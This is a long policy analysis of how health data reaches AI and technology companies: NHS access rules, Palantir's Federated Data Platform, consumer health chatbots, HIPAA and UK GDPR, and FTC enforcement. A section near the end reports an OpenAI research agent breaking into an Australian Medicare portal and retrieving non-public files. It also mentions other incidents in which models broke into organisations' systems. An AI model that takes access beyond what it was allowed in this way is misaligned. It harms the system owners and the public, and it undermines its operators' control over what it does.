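Supporters of the policy argue that a fine on a hospital takes money from patients, who may be the same people whose data it mishandled. Opponents say the policy gives managers less to fear. Critics also say that the regulator is too lenient with companies. Open Rights Group's *ICO’s failure to enforce is putting the public at risk* describes how the campaign group's staff asked the ICO to investigate Meta's plan to train AI on users' posts and photographs. The ICO closed the complaints after talking to Meta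 and would not disclose what they had discussed.

Companies that handle health data now face penalties for poor security. In March 2025 the ICO fined Advanced, a software supplier to the NHS, £3.07 million after a ransomware attack. It was the ICO's first fine on a data processor. DeepMind had avoided a penalty in 2017 because it was a processor. But the ICO fined Advanced for failing to protect its systems, and nobody alleged a similar failure with Foresight.

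People who disagree with the ICO's decision have few options. Under the Data Protection Act 2018 they can ask a tribunal to make the ICO deal with a complaint, but the tribunal cannot use this power to reconsider whether the ICO's answer was right. In April 2026 the First-tier Tribunal (2026) struck out one such application because the ICO had already answered the complaint. Someone in that position would normally have to seek judicial review in the High Court, which is expensive and examines whether the decision was lawful.

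When the Information Commission replaced the ICO, it inherited these policies and a commitment to support economic growth. In January 2026 two cabinet ministers had asked the regulator for a plan to enable "safe AI-powered innovation", and ICO (2026) set out its response on 29 May. In the plan, the regulator promises companies more certainty about the rules and says it will work to make sure consumers can trust AI. A regulator can do both, but how it handles a complaint about an NHS project that ministers have publicly praised will show which matters more to it.

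### Who lost access

NHS England acted within a day of the GPs' letter, without a regulator's order. During the pause, the academics lost the use of the records, the model they had trained and the results they had not yet exported. DeepMind, by contrast, had kept its records and its app throughout the ICO's investigation.

The effect on everyone else was small. The consortium lost the power to approve new projects, but most of the other 70 projects on the minister's list were still using the data in June 2025. medConfidential wanted an audit of all of them. Meta was unaffected, while AWS and Databricks lost a project they had helped to publicise.

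Publicity seems to have mattered more than any formal check. medConfidential's *The new Health Data Research Service could be good* (2026) argues that the project collapsed only because HDR UK issued a press release about it. This explanation of the timing is persuasive, since the GPs objected after the launch and the advisory group had not discussed the project beforehand. The claim that nobody had any evidence in advance goes too far, because the NHS had a representative on the board that approved Foresight. medConfidential wants the new Health Data Research Service to publish every use of data in one register, which would let outsiders object before training begins.

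In July 2025 medConfidential understood that the model was in a locked folder in NHS England's environment, and a year later it described the project as still paused. Deleting the model would add little to the researchers' loss, because they could retrain it in about four days if they got the records back.

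## Palantir and the NHS Federated Data Platform, 2023–2026

Palantir, an American data analytics company, does a much larger job for the NHS than the technology companies that worked on Foresight, which could not see any patient's record. It supplies the Federated Data Platform, software that most English hospital trusts now use to manage waiting lists, operating theatres or discharges. In 2026 NHS England admitted that some Palantir engineers could access records that identify patients.

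Palantir sells software that brings an organisation's data together, and is not a frontier AI developer. NHS England hired it as a data processor. The ICO decided in 2017 that DeepMind had held the same role. The platform is therefore a test of whether the rules for controllers and processors can restrain a large technology company once hospitals rely on its software.

### The platform and the contract

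A hospital may keep its theatre timetable, test results and waiting list in separate systems that cannot exchange data. The platform sits on top of them and gives staff one combined view. Powell's (2026) briefing for MPs, *What's happening with the NHS Federated Data Platform?*, explains that the platform does this without copying everything into a central database. Each participating trust and integrated care board (ICB), a body that plans health services for its area, has its own version, called an instance.

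| Part of the platform | What it holds | Data controller |
|---|---|---|
| Trust's instance | The trust's own data, such as waiting lists and theatre bookings | The trust |
| ICB's instance | Data for planning local services | The ICB |
| National instance | Data for national planning, without names or NHS numbers | NHS England |
| National Data Integration Tenant (NDIT) | A few national datasets that arrive with patients' identities attached | NHS England |

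NHS England uses the NDIT to prepare data and remove identifying details before passing it to the rest of the national platform. In mid-2026 the NDIT held only a few datasets, including cancer waiting times and records of patients on "virtual wards", who receive hospital care at home. The 2026 dispute over access was about these datasets, not the whole population's medical histories.

NHS England awarded the contract in November 2023 to a group led by Palantir that included the consultancies Accenture and PwC. The contract is worth up to £330 million over seven years. According to NHS England's *Contract explainer*, Palantir may use NHS data only to provide the service. It cannot sell the data, even in anonymised form, or use it to develop its own products, for example by training an AI model. Palantir must also keep the data in the UK, and its staff abroad cannot open personal data.

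These terms are much tighter than those in the Royal Free's 2015 agreement with Google. NHS England can also take control of the service in an extreme event. But it can enforce the ban on other uses only if it finds out about a breach, so it depends on its own records of what the company's staff do.

The contract lets Palantir keep what it learns from the work. The company owns Foundry, the product it used to build the platform, while NHS England owns the shared data definitions and the tools it commissioned. Martin Wrigley, an MP who had studied the contract, told ministers that it was the first he had seen to cover "know-how", all of which belonged to Palantir. If its engineers learn from surgeons how to design a better theatre timetable, the company can presumably sell that design to other hospitals without using any NHS records. DeepMind stood to gain from Streams in much the same way.

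The platform's best-known tools track waiting lists, theatre bookings, cancer care and vaccinations. Some tools use AI. In August 2025 the government announced a trial at Chelsea and Westminster Hospital of an AI tool, hosted on the platform, that drafts patients' discharge documents. Palantir also sells software that connects Foundry to language models from other companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

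NHS England does not name any AI models or their developers in its explainer. A frontier AI developer could receive patients' data through the platform by supplying a model, and patients would have no easy way to learn that it was involved. Under the UK GDPR, a processor must impose the same data protection duties on any subcontractor that handles the data, so the developer, like the processor, could not lawfully use the records for training.

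### Who could see identifiable records

*NDIT* (2025) is NHS England's July 2025 data protection impact assessment for the National Data Integration Tenant. NHS England wrote in it that only its own staff could see directly identifiable records in the tenant. The National Data Guardian and the ICO had both reviewed the programme's assessment.

On 10 May 2026 *The Guardian* reported on a leaked briefing that described a new "admin" role for outside staff. According to The Next Web's *NHS England gives Palantir contractors broader access to patient data* (2026), anyone working in the NDIT had previously needed approval for each dataset, which the briefing described as "too inconvenient". The new role gave contractors broad access through a single approval, which required government security clearance and the agreement of an NHS England director or someone more senior.

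The new role is reasonable for a service that runs day and night, but it replaces a check before access with one after it. Under the old rules, an engineer tracing a fault that affected five datasets would make five requests, and someone at NHS England would consider each one before the engineer saw anything. Under the new role, the engineer can start at once, and NHS England can find out afterwards from its logs what the engineer opened.

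Dr Nicola Byrne, by then the National Data Guardian, wrote in response on 3 June that her office had not known that contractors could see identifiable information, and that she had asked NHS England to explain.

Two weeks later MPs questioned Preet Kaur Gill, then the minister for health innovation. According to the Health and Social Care Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026), she said she was "very sorry" but that correcting the document "did not change who has access". Digital Health's *Health minister apologises for NHSE error on FDP data access* (2026) reported that she called the mistake a documentation error that had not affected the platform's safeguards.

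NHS England's *Response to the National Data Guardian's request for clarification* reports that three Palantir engineers had administrative access to the NDIT, which they used to maintain its settings and security. As of 15 June, another 33 engineers from various suppliers had narrower access for particular projects. NHS England said that engineers did not routinely look at patient data, that it rechecked administrative access every three months, and that a team audited all activity monthly. It apologised, corrected the assessment and said it was looking for ways to reduce suppliers' access.

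Gill was right that fixing the document did not widen anyone's access, but she did not address the new role, which had changed how contractors obtained access. The error was also more than a documentation problem, because NHS England's assessment was wrong about who had access, and the Guardian and the ICO had used it to judge whether the safeguards were adequate. In the Royal Free case, the problem had been that the assessment came too late.

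A mistake seems more likely than the concealment implied by the headline of Stan (2026), *NHS England admits it hid Palantir's access to patient data*. Ayub Bhayat, the NHS England official responsible for the platform, told MPs that its website had been clear about suppliers' access since January 2024. If so, anyone comparing the two public documents could have seen that they conflicted, and NHS England had little to gain from hiding in one what it disclosed in the other.

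NHS England had told Byrne that the access was technically necessary, but in her updated statement of 28 July she said she could not verify this independently (National Data Guardian, 2026). She also warned that confidence quickly erodes when the NHS does not follow its principle of "no surprises" for patients.

Nobody outside the NHS could readily check the access either. When Wrigley asked whether NHS England was auditing itself, Bhayat confirmed that it was, through a separate team. The ICO can investigate, but it had not commented formally on the new role when the story broke in May. Nobody produced evidence that Palantir had misused the records, so the case for a penalty would have been against NHS England for its inaccurate paperwork.

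### GP records and the rise in opt-outs

The platform mainly holds hospital data. GP records would make it far more useful, because they follow a person from birth and cover illnesses that never lead to a hospital visit. But each practice controls its own records, so neither Palantir nor NHS England can simply add them.

In the June hearing, the MP Ben Coleman cited a *Financial Times* report about Matthew Swindells, who chaired a group of hospital trusts in north-west London. Coleman said Swindells had argued for extending Palantir's work to GP data even though, according to board papers, he was excluded from decisions about the company. Gill replied that she understood that none of the people named in the report had helped to choose the supplier. She did not answer the question about GP records.

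Another MP, Jen Craft, raised a *Guardian* report that officials had warned the previous Health Secretary that Palantir's public profile would probably make it harder to bring in GP data locally. The officials had reason to worry, because GPs had already used their control of records as leverage. In August 2024 the British Medical Association began collective action over funding in England. The measures practices could choose from included withdrawing from agreements that shared data only for purposes beyond direct care, and refusing to sign new ones. The dispute was not about Palantir, but a practice could take the same steps over the platform.

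Patients cannot block the platform so easily. Many have instead registered a national data opt-out, which covers research and planning but not a patient's own care. In a letter to MPs dated 21 August, James Frith, who succeeded Gill as minister, said that about 20,000 people opted out when NHS England announced the platform in 2023, and about 60,000 more in the four months before the letter (Stanciuc, 2026, *Health minister says mistrust of Palantir is pushing NHS patients*).

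The recent rise is about 0.1% of England's population. By comparison, the abandoned 2021 plan to collect GP records took the opt-out rate from below 1% to above 5%. Frith attributed the new opt-outs to increased media interest, but still worried that the government might not achieve the benefits of its ten-year health plan "if patients stop sharing their data".

Opting out does not remove anyone from the platform. In her June statement, Byrne said the opt-out did not apply because the NHS was using the platform solely to support care. She removed that passage in July, saying it was outside the scope of her statement and might have caused confusion. The rule is hard to follow because the opt-out covers planning, and Powell's briefing lists national planning among the platform's uses. But NHS England removes names before most national use, and the opt-out does not cover data that the NHS treats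 as anonymised.

A patient who opts out in protest at Palantir therefore mainly withdraws their data from medical research, much of it done by universities unconnected to the company, and has little effect on Palantir itself. If enough people did the same, AI developers that need representative research data could end up worse off than Palantir.

### Benefits and dependence

NHS England and the government defend the platform mainly by citing its results. Gill told MPs in June that 139 trusts were using it and 170 had signed up. Bhayat said that 117 of the 134 acute trusts, which run general hospitals, were benefiting by the end of March, against a contractual target of 100. He added that NHS England had used the platform to set up a meningitis B vaccination programme within weeks. Officials also say that more than 100,000 additional patients have had procedures because of the platform.

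That last figure is the weakest part of the defence. The campaign group Foxglove found that the government had added a caveat to its notes on method saying it could not confirm that the platform had caused the increase. Sarah Scobie of the Nuffield Trust, a health think tank, similarly told MPs that nobody knows what would have happened without the platform.

Matt Hennessy, the chief data officer for NHS Greater Manchester, explained how the figures can make any new system look better than it is. Suppose a hospital has 10,000 names on its waiting list, and 1,500 belong to people who have died, been treated elsewhere or no longer need treatment. Software that finds those names shortens the list by 15%, but the other 8,500 patients may wait as long as before. Cleaning the list is still worthwhile, since staff stop booking appointments for people who will not come. Hennessy thought trusts and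 ICBs with poor systems gained most. Some of those with good systems already had similar tools.

The hospitals that gain most from the platform may also find it hardest to leave. Hennessy compared it to a bank vault, in which each trust has its own deposit box and uses the bank's tools. A trust that moved to another bank could take the contents of its box but not all of the tools. NHS England's ownership of the data definitions makes leaving easier, and the explainer says the contract includes terms for moving data and services to another supplier. Nigel Shadbolt of the Open Data Institute advised MPs to get a guarantee that the definitions contain none of Palantir's intellectual property.

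Trusts had some choice about joining, though less than officials suggested. In its October 2025 planning guidance, NHS England told trusts that they "should" use the platform. After trusts queried this, it clarified that they could keep their own tools if those were better. Every hospital trust in Greater Manchester uses at least one of the platform's tools, but the integrated care board has kept its own system.

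### The decision to extend to 2029

The first three years of the contract end in March 2027. The contract would have ended then if ministers had done nothing to extend it, although people often describe this as a break clause. Officials told MPs that the NHS had to notify Palantir by December 2026 if it did not want to continue.

On 3 June the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *MPs warn that Palantir's increasing presence in the UK public sector* (2026) urged the government to leave the Palantir contract in 2027 and either build a replacement or find a British supplier. The committee was more worried about the state's dependence on a few American companies than about patient privacy. By the end of October two select committees had recommended against extending the contract, according to Powell. In its reply to the science committee, the government neither promised to end the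 contract nor ruled out ending it.

Byrne advised Frith in October to give public and professional trust "substantial weight" when choosing suppliers. She did not recommend a particular decision about the contract, according to the summary of her letter in the National Data Guardian's *NDG advises minister on public and professional trust in the FDP* (2026).

In early November the press reported that a government review had judged it too disruptive to replace Palantir within four months. Foxglove disputed this. Hegarty (2026), in *Three questions for ministers to answer about Palantir’s NHS contract*, pointed out that the contract required Palantir to provide up to 24 months of support after termination, so ministers could have ended the contract without switching the platform off.

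Frith announced a two-year extension of Palantir's contract on 16 November. He called it "a bridge, not the destination", according to *UK to end Palantir's NHS contract in 2029, not now* (Stan, 2026). The government will start a new tender in the second half of 2027 and expects the process to take 18 months. It wants open standards and more British technology, but foreign companies will be able to bid. Frith did not say whether Palantir could. Palantir called the decision "good news for patients and for the NHS" and promised to invest more in the UK.

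If Hegarty read the contract correctly, Palantir could have run the platform until early 2029 even without the extension. But Rob Thompson, the chief technology officer for the NHS and the health department, told MPs that leaving Palantir would mean halting development so that a new platform could catch up. Under the extension, Palantir can keep adding tools and hospitals, which brings the benefits sooner but makes it harder to switch later.

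The timetable is also tight. A tender that starts in July 2027 and takes 18 months would finish in January 2029, about two months before the extension runs out. One that starts in October 2027 would finish too late. The contract allows two further one-year extensions, to March 2031, and Thompson estimated that changing supplier can take one to three years. Palantir could therefore still be running the platform after 2029 even if it loses the tender. An independent evaluation led by Imperial College London will not deliver its final report until 2029, probably too late to influence the choice of supplier.

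### The single patient record

The Health Bill could change who controls medical records much more than the platform has. Under the platform, each trust still controls its own instance, and GP practices still decide whether to share their records. The bill's single patient record would combine information that separate organisations now hold.

Ali, a trainee GP, describes the proposal as a shift in control from clinicians to politicians. At present, a practice's partners can refuse to give a company their patients' records, but a refusal would protect much less once the same history is in a national record. NHS England is merging with the health department, so ministers will probably also gain more direct control of the national part of the Federated Data Platform.

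Central control could benefit patients, because one accountable body could set strict terms for every company and publish them. But a company would need to persuade only one organisation instead of thousands of practices, and the government has kept the power over confidentiality that the National Data Guardian asked MPs to remove.

It is not yet clear whether patients will be able to refuse a single record. The existing opt-out would not be enough, because the record is mainly for care. In June, Craft asked Gill what the government would do differently about privacy after its experience with the platform. Gill replied that ministers had not started work on data privacy for the record but had begun to draw up some principles. Thompson promised to look carefully at opting in and opting out. On 1 December, an opinion article on PoliticsHome was still calling for patients' rights to be written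 into the bill.

By then the bill had passed the House of Commons, where MPs debated its final stages on 7 and 8 September (the dates given in a Health Foundation briefing), and was before the Lords. The government has not chosen a supplier for the record. Thompson told MPs that the record would be a very different technical job from the Federated Data Platform, and that Palantir was free to bid for it.

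## Health data that reaches AI companies outside NHS access rules

Patients can share their own health information with AI companies without anyone's approval, for example by copying a blood test result from the NHS App into ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot. The advisory groups, secure data environments and national data opt-out do not apply here, and ministers have no say, although they will choose the company that runs the single patient record. AI companies also receive health data when hospitals buy their software, and they can train models on medical datasets unconnected to the NHS.

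### Health questions put to chatbots

More than 230 million people ask ChatGPT about health or wellness each week, according to an OpenAI analysis reported in Becker's Hospital Review's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Health*. Axios' *OpenAI's ChatGPT Health tools spark safety debate* (2026) put the daily figure at more than 40 million. The weekly number is about four times the number of people in Foresight's training data. If each weekly user typed 100 words a week about their health, an assumption made only for illustration, they would write about 1.2 trillion words a year, while Foresight's researchers had 8 to 10 billion medical events.

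Chats are a poor substitute for records in some ways. A hospital record usually gives the diagnosis and treatment, whereas someone who types "I've had chest pain since Tuesday" may never come back to say whether it was a heart attack or a pulled muscle. A chat may also be about someone else, such as the user's mother. But chats include symptoms that people never take to a doctor, described in their own words, which a company building a medical chatbot needs to understand.

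OpenAI can train its models on conversations from personal accounts unless the user turns this off, and turning it off affects only new conversations. Questions about health are treated the same way as any others. By default, OpenAI does not train on conversations from business accounts.

### Products that connect medical records

On 7 January 2026, OpenAI announced ChatGPT Health, a separate part of ChatGPT where users could link medical records, Apple Health and fitness apps (*Introducing ChatGPT Health*, 2026). OpenAI obtained the American records through b.well, a partner that connects to healthcare providers. It opened the product to a small group of early users and offered everyone else a waiting list.

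OpenAI's *What is ChatGPT Health?* (2026) excluded users in the UK, Switzerland and the European Economic Area, and limited medical records to adults in the United States. Health Tech World's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Health* linked the exclusion to strict privacy laws in those countries. That is plausible, but the cost of connecting to dozens of national health systems could also have been a reason.

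OpenAI fully launched Health in ChatGPT on 23 July, for American users only (*Launching Health in ChatGPT*, 2026). A user signs in to her hospital's patient portal and agrees to share her records, and OpenAI receives a copy. She can ask ChatGPT to compare a new cholesterol result with earlier ones, or to find a restaurant that suits her allergies. If she disconnects the hospital, OpenAI deletes the copied records within 30 days, but details already in her chats remain until she deletes the chats.

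OpenAI also changed its promise about training between the two versions. In January it said that it would not train its main models on any chat in the separate health space. The promise now covers connected records and any conversation that uses them, according to OpenAI's *Health in ChatGPT* (2026). All other chats follow the user's ordinary training setting. In January, a user who had connected no records could ask about her diabetes in the health space and keep the chat out of training. Since July she has had to change her settings to be sure of the same protection, unless she still has a project left over from the earlier version.

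OpenAI's rivals offer similar products. The details on training in this table are the companies' own statements.

| Product | Launch | Where | Health data it can use | Does the company train on it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ChatGPT | November 2022 | UK, US and most other countries | Whatever users type or upload | Yes on personal accounts, unless the user turns training off |
| ChatGPT Health, first version | January 2026, early users | Most countries, but not the UK, Switzerland or the European Economic Area | Medical records (US only), Apple Health, fitness apps | No |
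| Health in ChatGPT | July 2026 | US | Medical records, Apple Health, laboratory tests | Not on connected data or chats that use it |
| Claude, from Anthropic | January 2026 | US, paying subscribers | Medical records, laboratory tests, phone health apps | Not on connected health data |
| Copilot Health, from Microsoft | March 2026 | US | Medical records, laboratory tests, wearable devices | No |

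Outsiders cannot easily check any of the answers in the last column. A patient who suspected that a company had trained on her records would face the problem Matt Dinerstein faced in Chicago, because only the company would know whether it had.

### Why HIPAA usually does not apply, and what UK GDPR requires

HIPAA, the American health privacy law, covers healthcare providers, insurers and the companies that work for them. When a patient connects her hospital's portal to ChatGPT, HIPAA binds the hospital until it sends the records. OpenAI receives them at the patient's request, not as the hospital's contractor, so HIPAA does not cover OpenAI's copy. The hospital can rarely refuse to send them, because federal rules restrict it from blocking patients' access to their records through an app they choose.

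OpenAI makes the same distinction on its help page. It does not offer hospitals a business associate agreement, the contract that HIPAA requires, for the consumer version of ChatGPT, and it directs them to separate versions designed for healthcare. Amazon is in a different position with the assistant it provides to patients of One Medical, its chain of clinics, because One Medical is a healthcare provider covered by HIPAA.

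Where HIPAA does not apply, American consumers rely on the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which can act against unfair or deceptive business practices. Under its Health Breach Notification Rule, apps that hold personal health records must tell users if they disclose those records without permission. Some states go further, including Washington, whose My Health My Data Act requires consent for collecting health data beyond what a service needs and lets people sue over violations.

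UK GDPR applies to any organisation that handles the personal data of people it offers services to in the UK, so it has no gap like HIPAA's. If a patient in Leeds pastes her blood results into ChatGPT, OpenAI is a controller because it decides what happens to the text. It must tell her what it does with the data and assess the risks, and she can ask it to erase what she sent.

UK GDPR requires a further justification for using health data, and for a consumer chatbot this will usually have to be explicit consent. A company might be able to answer a user's health question on that basis if it clearly asked for consent. Training on the chat is harder to justify, because a setting that is on by default is not explicit consent. A company can reduce the harm by not seeking out health data in ordinary chats and by trying to remove personal details before training, but UK GDPR has no general exemption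 for health data collected by accident.

The duty of confidentiality adds much less protection when a patient shares health data with a chatbot company than it does in a hospital. The law is unsettled on whether the company owes her that duty, and she would have to bring the case herself.

In June 2025 the ICO fined the genetic testing company 23andMe £2.31 million for failing to protect customers' data from hackers. This was the ICO's most prominent recent case about consumer health data, but it did not address what a company may do with health information that customers give it willingly.

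### AI tools that health services buy

When a nurse asks an AI assistant bought by the hospital to summarise emails about a patient, the patient's details go to the supplier's servers. The supplier acts as the hospital's processor, as DeepMind did for the Royal Free, so the hospital is not releasing records in the usual sense. NHS England's data advisers do not review each purchase.

The most widespread example is Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant built into Word, Outlook and Teams. More than 30,000 staff at 90 NHS organisations tried it, and in October 2025 the government estimated that it had saved each of them 43 minutes a day. Copilot relies partly on OpenAI's models, which Microsoft runs on its own cloud. Microsoft says it does not train its general models on customers' questions, Copilot's answers or the files Copilot reads. Its standard terms do let it process customers' data for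 its own business operations, such as billing and financial reporting.

A supplier that keeps this promise can still learn a lot from the work, such as which features staff use and where they give up, without reading anything about a patient. Palantir's NHS contract also lets the company keep its "know-how".

The government announced in July 2026 that AI in the NHS App would direct patients to a GP, a pharmacy or an emergency department. *NHS App gets AI triage in GBP 10bn tech overhaul* (Stan, 2026) reports that the government expects the tool to reach 200,000 patients in the first year and every user by April 2028. The government said a trial at a Sussex practice had cut phone queues by 29%, but it had not published the evidence.

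The NHS App could bring some health questions back under NHS control. If a man with chest pain types his symptoms into ChatGPT, OpenAI decides how to use them, within the law. If he uses the NHS App instead, an NHS body should be the data controller, and the supplier should be able to use his answers only on that body's instructions. Patients will switch only if the NHS tool is at least as useful as the chatbot they already have.

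The same package includes AI scribes, which transcribe a consultation and draft the notes. Scribes create new data: a recording, a transcript, a draft and the doctor's corrections. The corrections are especially useful to a developer because they identify its model's errors. A supplier that used them to improve its own product would be a controller and would need its own legal ground. If the contract let the supplier anonymise them first, data protection law would no longer limit its use of the anonymised data.

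David Strain, who chairs the British Medical Association's board of science, warned in *AI, private platforms, and the risk to NHS data sovereignty* (2026) that the use of AI in the NHS could make it "a data provider to platforms it does not control". He wants data that AI creates from NHS care to remain under NHS control. He also noted that the American CLOUD Act can oblige US companies to hand data to US authorities even if they store it in Britain, and that a hospital's contract cannot remove that obligation.

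American health companies are giving AI more direct access to records. On 3 September 2026 OpenAI announced tools that let healthcare organisations connect ChatGPT to patient records they are authorised to use (Broderick, 2026, *OpenAI announces new tools that connect ChatGPT with authorized patient records*). In November, CVS Health, Cigna and two companies that make software for doctors were testing OpenAI's agents, which operate other software much as a person would (Landi, 2026, *CVS Health, Cigna and Abridge collaborating with OpenAI to test computer-use agents*). The agents handle referrals and prior authorisations, which are insurers' advance approvals for treatment. To do that, an agent may have to open a patient's record, find the diagnosis and copy it into the insurer's website.

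An AI company that works for a hospital or insurer in this way is normally a business associate under HIPAA, as Google was for Ascension. Its contract may let it remove identifying details from patient data and keep the de-identified data, which it could then use for training because HIPAA would no longer apply. OpenAI says it does not train on business customers' data by default, but customers may be able to agree otherwise, so the protection depends on what each hospital or insurer signs.

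### Published and licensed medical data

AI companies can teach a model much of medicine without patient records. Textbooks, clinical guidelines and research papers are on the web, and PubMed, a free American index, lists tens of millions of papers, most with summaries. In 2023 Microsoft researchers found that GPT-4, a general OpenAI model with no special medical training, beat the pass mark on American medical licensing exam questions by more than 20 points. Exam questions are much more clear-cut than real cases, but the result shows how much a model can learn from published text.

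Researchers can also get real patient records fairly easily from outside the NHS. MIMIC-III, a free database from a Boston hospital, contains intensive-care data on more than 40,000 patients. Users can download a copy after they complete a course on research ethics and sign an agreement. Truveta, a company owned by American hospital groups, sells access to the records of more than 100 million patients, with identifying details removed.

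MIMIC covers one hospital's sickest patients, so training on it would give a model little information about people who see a GP twice a year. Truveta's data is far broader, but it may not include later records for patients who move to a hospital outside the group.

### Whether government agreements open up NHS records

Several agreements between ministers and AI companies mention public services, including memoranda signed with Anthropic in February 2025 and OpenAI in July 2025. Both memoranda are voluntary, and neither grants access to NHS records. Foxglove complained that the OpenAI memorandum was vague and warned that public data would be very valuable to the company.

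Britain and the United States agreed the Tech Prosperity Deal in September 2025, alongside large investments by American companies including Google, OpenAI and Microsoft. Privacy International's *Patient data and the healthcare AI boom* noted that the deal covered health, and that the government's ten-year plan for the NHS counted its "world-leading data" as an advantage. The campaign group worried about where this would lead, but did not identify any term that gave a company patient records. It also objected that the government's code of conduct for health technology works more as guidance than as protection.

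A memorandum could not by itself give a company access to patient records. A hospital that sent data to OpenAI because of a memorandum would still need a lawful ground under UK GDPR and a way to satisfy the duty of confidentiality. The agreements matter mainly because they make it easier for companies to win contracts, under which they may handle patients' data as suppliers. The Health Bill would matter more than any of these memorandums because it could change the law.

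The American government has done more to move records towards AI companies. In July 2025 companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Amazon made voluntary pledges to the federal agency that runs Medicare, the public insurance scheme for older people. The pledges aimed to make it easier for patients to send their records to apps, including AI assistants. They removed some practical obstacles but gave companies no right to take records without the patient's agreement.

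### How the FTC has punished misuse of health data

The FTC has brought several cases against apps that passed on health information. GoodRx, a prescription discount service, had told Facebook and Google about users' medicines and conditions. In February 2023, in the first case under the Health Breach Notification Rule, it agreed to pay $1.5 million and to ask the companies that had received the data to delete it. A month later the counselling service BetterHelp agreed to pay $7.8 million for sharing users' details with advertisers. The FTC did not penalise the technology companies that received the data in either case, just as the ICO acted only against the Royal Free.

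The FTC settled with Flo, a period-tracking app, in 2021 without a fine, but a private lawsuit by Flo's users against Flo, Meta and Google went further. Google agreed to pay $48 million to settle, and in August 2025 a California jury found Meta liable for unlawfully collecting the users' data. These cases were about data that apps sent for advertising and analytics, and none required proof that the data had trained an AI model.

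The FTC can require a company to delete a model as well as the data behind it, a remedy that British regulators did not use against DeepMind. In 2021 the FTC made Everalbum, a photo storage company, delete facial recognition models built with users' pictures. The closest case to health came in March 2022, when WW, formerly Weight Watchers, settled claims that its Kurbo diet app had collected information from children under 13 without their parents' consent. WW paid $1.5 million and had to destroy the data and any algorithms derived from it.

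Applying this remedy to a frontier model would be much harder. Suppose a company broke its promise and trained on a million connected medical records. If it had used them only in the last stage of training, it could return to the version it saved before that stage and redo the stage without them. If it had mixed them into the main training data, the only sure way to remove their influence would be to start again, at enormous cost. The company would argue that deleting a model used by hundreds of millions of people would be disproportionate when the records made up a tiny part of the training data. Everalbum and WW agreed to their orders in settlements, so no court had to decide how far the remedy could go.

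The FTC usually cannot impose a civil penalty for a first deceptive practice, but it can impose one of more than $50,000 for each breach of the Health Breach Notification Rule. In 2024 it warned companies that quietly changing their terms to allow AI training on customers' data might be unfair or deceptive. The warning is relevant to products such as Health in ChatGPT, because OpenAI's promise not to train on connected records is its own policy.

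On 14 October 2026 the FTC sent OpenAI and Anthropic document demands of more than 50 pages each (Curi, 2026, *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*). It asked about safety incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies. The investigation began in the summer, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). The incidents that prompted it mostly involved models that broke into other organisations' systems. But the FTC could also use the privacy policies to compare what the companies promise users with what they do, including with health data.

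Eight states sued OpenAI on the same day under consumer protection laws, alleging that ChatGPT gave dangerous medical advice and exposed vulnerable users to harmful conversations (Levy, 2026, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*). The medical claim concerns the advice users received, so a win for the states might lead OpenAI to make the chatbot more careful without changing what data it collects. States can still be a bigger financial threat than the FTC. Meta had recently agreed to an $18 billion settlement over children's safety, 12,000 times what GoodRx paid.

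### The breach of an Australian Medicare portal

On 19 June 2026 an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to a data portal run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI's researchers had asked the agent to study medical spending. ABC News' *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026) reported that the portal held totals for health spending and drug subsidies. The agent retrieved public and non-public files, but OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached patients' records, and the government said no personal information had been accessed.

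OpenAI had recorded the incident internally by 12 August but did not email Services Australia until 10 September, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which drew on documents tabled in the Australian parliament. The company sent the email to an address meant for tip-offs from the public, and the news then took nine days to reach the prime minister's office.

Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, announced the Medicare portal breach on 24 September and ordered an urgent review (Coker, 2026, *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*). The government closed the portal and moved the data to more secure systems. In early October, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised to members of parliament and described new internal safeguards (White, *OpenAI outlines updated safety measures in response to Australia Medicare portal breach*).

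On 10 November the government accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reported plans for an AI safety regulator that could impose significant penalties, including on companies that failed to report incidents quickly. The review also suggested making it a crime to fail to prevent harm by an AI model. Albanese called the direct effects "minor" and did not say directly whether OpenAI had avoided charges because it had broken no law.

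The agent did not obtain anyone's health data, but the breach exposed a weakness in rules based on applications and contracts. Those rules assume that a company knows when it is seeking data, but OpenAI said its models had taken actions the company did not intend. A controlled environment can limit what approved users do, but a health service also has to protect the systems it has not opened to outside users.

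### How much of a developer's health data the English rules reach

NHS access rules cover a small part of the health data available to frontier AI developers. They govern records that NHS bodies hold, mainly when outsiders want them for research or planning. They do not cover the medical literature, American records or what people tell chatbots. When an NHS hospital buys an AI tool, data protection law and confidentiality apply, but the research approvals do not. AI companies do not publish a breakdown of their training data, so outsiders cannot calculate what share of it NHS rules cover, but GPT-4's exam results suggest that the companies could build medically knowledgeable chatbots without NHS records.

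The opposing argument is that the excluded data is the most valuable. Strain calls NHS data one of the world's most valuable collections of long-term health records, and cites an estimate that better use of it could generate up to £10 billion a year. Privacy International makes a similar point about records that may span a patient's whole life. To learn which healthy 45-year-olds will have kidney failure at 65, a model needs 20 years of information about the same people, including those who never became ill. ChatGPT has existed only since 2022, so nobody has used it for that long. In the United States, patients' histories are often split up as they change insurers and hospitals. The NHS number can link records of a patient's GP visits, prescriptions, operations and death.

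The £10 billion figure includes the benefits of better care as well as innovation by industry, so it does not show how much an AI company would gain. Other health records also cover long periods. DeepMind trained its kidney model on American veterans' records, and Denmark links its residents' health data over decades. In 2025 European researchers trained Delphi-2M, which forecasts diseases much as Foresight does, on data from about 400,000 UK Biobank participants. It worked reasonably well when they tested it on data from 1.9 million Danes. A developer may therefore not need records from everyone in England to build a useful forecasting model, though Denmark and UK Biobank have access rules too.

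The claim that NHS records have no substitute is strongest for research on rare diseases, for detecting side effects that appear years after a treatment, and for products that have to work on English patients. Developers doing this work have good reason to accept the NHS's conditions. A developer building a chatbot to explain blood tests does not need the records, and many patients will paste in their results themselves.
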